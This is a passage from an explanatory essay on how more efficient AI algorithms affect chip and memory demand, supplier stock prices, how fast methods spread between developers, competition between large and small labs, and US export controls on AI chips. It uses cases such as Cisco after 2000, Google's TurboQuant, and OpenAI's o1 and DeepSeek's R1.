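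The history of ordinary computers supports both sides. The cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computing in the United States grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then declined as a share of GDP even though computers kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI suggests that the market became saturated, since someone who already owns a phone gains little from a second one. The elasticity in the formula can therefore be well above one while lower prices open up new uses, then fall below one when most people have what they want.

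Epoch AI also notes that spending on AI computation rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving quickly. This shows that better algorithms don't always reduce spending. It is weaker evidence that they increase it, because nobody knows how much companies would have spent without them.

### Cisco after 2000

Nvidia's shareholders could lose money even if chip use grows. One participant in the Hacker News thread imagined the AI market growing tenfold while the GPU work per task halved, which would multiply demand for GPUs by five. But the participant thought Nvidia's share price was based on expected growth of 40% a year for ten years, or about 29-fold, so fivefold growth would be a severe disappointment.

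Competition could hurt profits too. Suppose a chip costs $1 to make and sells for $10. If rivals force the price down to $2, the profit on each chip falls from $9 to $1, and the company has to sell nine times as many to earn the same total profit.

Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic, is the usual precedent. According to Fortune (2026), it was briefly the world's most valuable company, worth over $500 billion in March 2000. By October 2002 it was worth about $60 billion, a fall of 88%. Its shares did not regain their 2000 high until December 2025, even though internet use grew enormously in the meantime.

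Cisco's profits suffered much less than its share price. It lost about $1 billion in its 2001 financial year, after writing off about $2 billion of inventory, and was profitable again the next year. The main problem was that investors had paid for growth that did not come. The crash happened because telephone and internet companies had built too much and many ran out of money, not because of a better algorithm. Cisco's history is therefore good evidence that a supplier's shares can collapse while use of its product grows, but little evidence of whether an algorithmic gain would cause such a collapse.

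### TurboQuant and the memory makers

In March 2026 Google publicised TurboQuant, a method for compressing the KV cache, and shares in memory makers fell. The method applies a random rotation to each list of numbers, which spreads out unusually large values, then rounds each number to one of a few levels chosen to suit the resulting distribution. It can use one more bit per number to correct for the rounding, so that attention scores are right on average. In the researchers' tests, 3.5 bits per number worked as well as 16, which makes the cache 4.6 times smaller.

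Investors had reason to think AI might need less memory, because TurboQuant shrinks the cache. But it doesn't shrink the model's parameters, which take up much of the memory when texts are short. Developers were already compressing caches in other ways, such as latent attention. Operators can also use spare memory to serve more users or process longer texts. As with DeepSeek-V3, the market was reacting to research that was not new. Google's researchers had released their paper in April 2025.

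Demand did not collapse as feared. On 25 June Micron, an American memory maker, rose more than 17% to a record high after forecasting much higher profits than analysts expected. Its shares had more than tripled since January, and customers had committed $22 billion to secure supplies, according to AsiaOne's *Global chip stocks jump as blowout Micron results reignite AI rally* (2026). JP Morgan saw little sign that high prices were reducing demand. Micron's shares jumped again in July, when Samsung announced record profits and warned of a long shortage, according to International Business Times' *Micron Shares Surge Nearly 15%* (2026). By September Google itself was reusing old memory from retired servers in new AI servers, according to XenoSpectrum's *退役サーバーからDDR4を回収 Googleがメモリ供給防衛へ踏み込む* (2026).

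Memory shares fell sharply later, but for other reasons. On 13 October, SK Hynix lost 10.09% and Samsung 7.39%. Küstür (2026), in *Samsung ve SK Hynix hisseleri çakıldı*, attributes the falls to the production plans of CXMT, a Chinese competitor, and to doubts about spending on AI. In 2026, new competition and doubts about customers' spending were at least as dangerous to these companies as a new algorithm.

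### How quickly a method spreads

A better algorithm changes who leads only if rivals cannot copy it quickly. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024, but hid the model's full reasoning and did not publish the training method. Eleven weeks later, on 28 November, Alibaba released the parameters of QwQ-32B-Preview, a smaller reasoning model. DeepSeek's R1 followed on 20 January 2025, just over four months after OpenAI's preview. It performed about as well as the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released less than seven weeks earlier.

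OpenAI had developed the method before September, so its actual lead was longer than four months. Rivals may also have been working on similar ideas. But they learned from the announcement that training a model to reason at length worked, so they no longer had to wonder whether the approach was worth the money. DeepSeek then published its method and R1's parameters, so the next developer did not have to rediscover it. Employees who change companies also spread knowledge, including knowledge of what failed. Distillation can spread abilities even when the method stays secret.

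A public method can still spread slowly. Meta's first mixture-of-experts models, Llama 4, came out 11 months after DeepSeek released V2 and described its design. A developer that changes a model's basic design has to retrain the model and write new kernels, the programs that carry out each calculation on the chip.

A lack of suitable chips can delay a new method even longer. In a 2020 essay, the researcher Sara Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks are the main example. Researchers had worked out many of the important ideas by the end of the 1980s, but the networks became dominant only after GPUs made them fast enough in the early 2010s.

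Today's GPUs are built for large matrix multiplications. Suppose a new method needs a tenth of the operations but follows an irregular pattern, so that a GPU runs at 4% of its rated speed instead of 40%. The job would take just as long. Benefiting from the method would require a different chip, which takes years to design and manufacture. An algorithm that did not need Nvidia's chips would threaten the company most, but it would probably spread most slowly because of this delay.

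### Large developers and small ones

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of a better algorithm. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer, including the largest, build a better model. A developer with a large budget therefore usually reaches each new ability first, and others reach it later as the cost falls.

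The gap between a leader and a smaller rival depends on whether the gain grows with scale. Suppose the leader can use 10,000 units of computation and the rival 1,000. With a constant tenfold gain, the rival reaches the leader's old position, but the leader is still ten times ahead. With a gain that grows with scale, like the cube-root example in the section on training, the leader's effective compute rises to a million and the rival's to about 32,000, so the gap widens from tenfold to 32-fold.

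Josephson expects this second pattern to matter most, because the largest gains have come from the transformer and other methods that work best at scale. Large companies can also test ideas at the sizes where such gains appear. Tom Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few experiments are as large as the leading models. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, more than most outsiders can afford.

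Josephson's argument has little historical evidence behind it, since by his own account nearly all the gains of this type came from the transformer and its derivatives. The transformer also took little compute to test, as a modern GPU could train the smaller model in the original paper in under two and a half hours. A small group could have invented it, but only developers with much larger budgets could get most of its benefit.

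Data from OpenRouter suggest that no developer keeps its lead for long. Demirer and colleagues found that the most popular model usually stayed on top for only a few months, and that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point in 2025, though all three are rich companies. Open models cost around 90% less than closed ones with similar test scores, yet their share of tokens rose only to 45% in August and fell back to 25% by December. Cheap methods let small developers enter the market, but customers still paid more for closed models.

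### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. If the largest algorithmic gains need large amounts of computation, these controls slow China's research as well as its training runs. Josephson concludes that the controls delay major breakthroughs without stopping progress. Sanderson and colleagues quote DeepSeek's head as saying that money had never been the problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

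If efficiency gains work at every scale, chip controls can only delay a rival. Suppose a country has a tenth of the leader's computing power and cannot get more. If it can use the same methods as the leader, it will match the leader's current models once training has become ten times as efficient. Estimates that count improvements in both models and data put that at one to five years. How long the controls can keep a rival from gaining a particular ability therefore depends on how fast efficiency improves, which researchers have not been able to estimate precisely.

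Sanderson and colleagues take DeepSeek-V3 as evidence that chip controls cannot stop a country from building models close to the best. They want governments to track research on algorithms as well as sales of hardware. Josephson adds that better algorithms also weaken rules based on a fixed threshold of training computation, because newer models below the threshold can match older ones above it.

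Distillation could shorten the delay further, since chip controls do not stop anyone from collecting a model's answers. But the controls also limit how widely a rival can use its own models. Even with equally efficient models and software, a country with a tenth of the chips can serve only about a tenth as many users.
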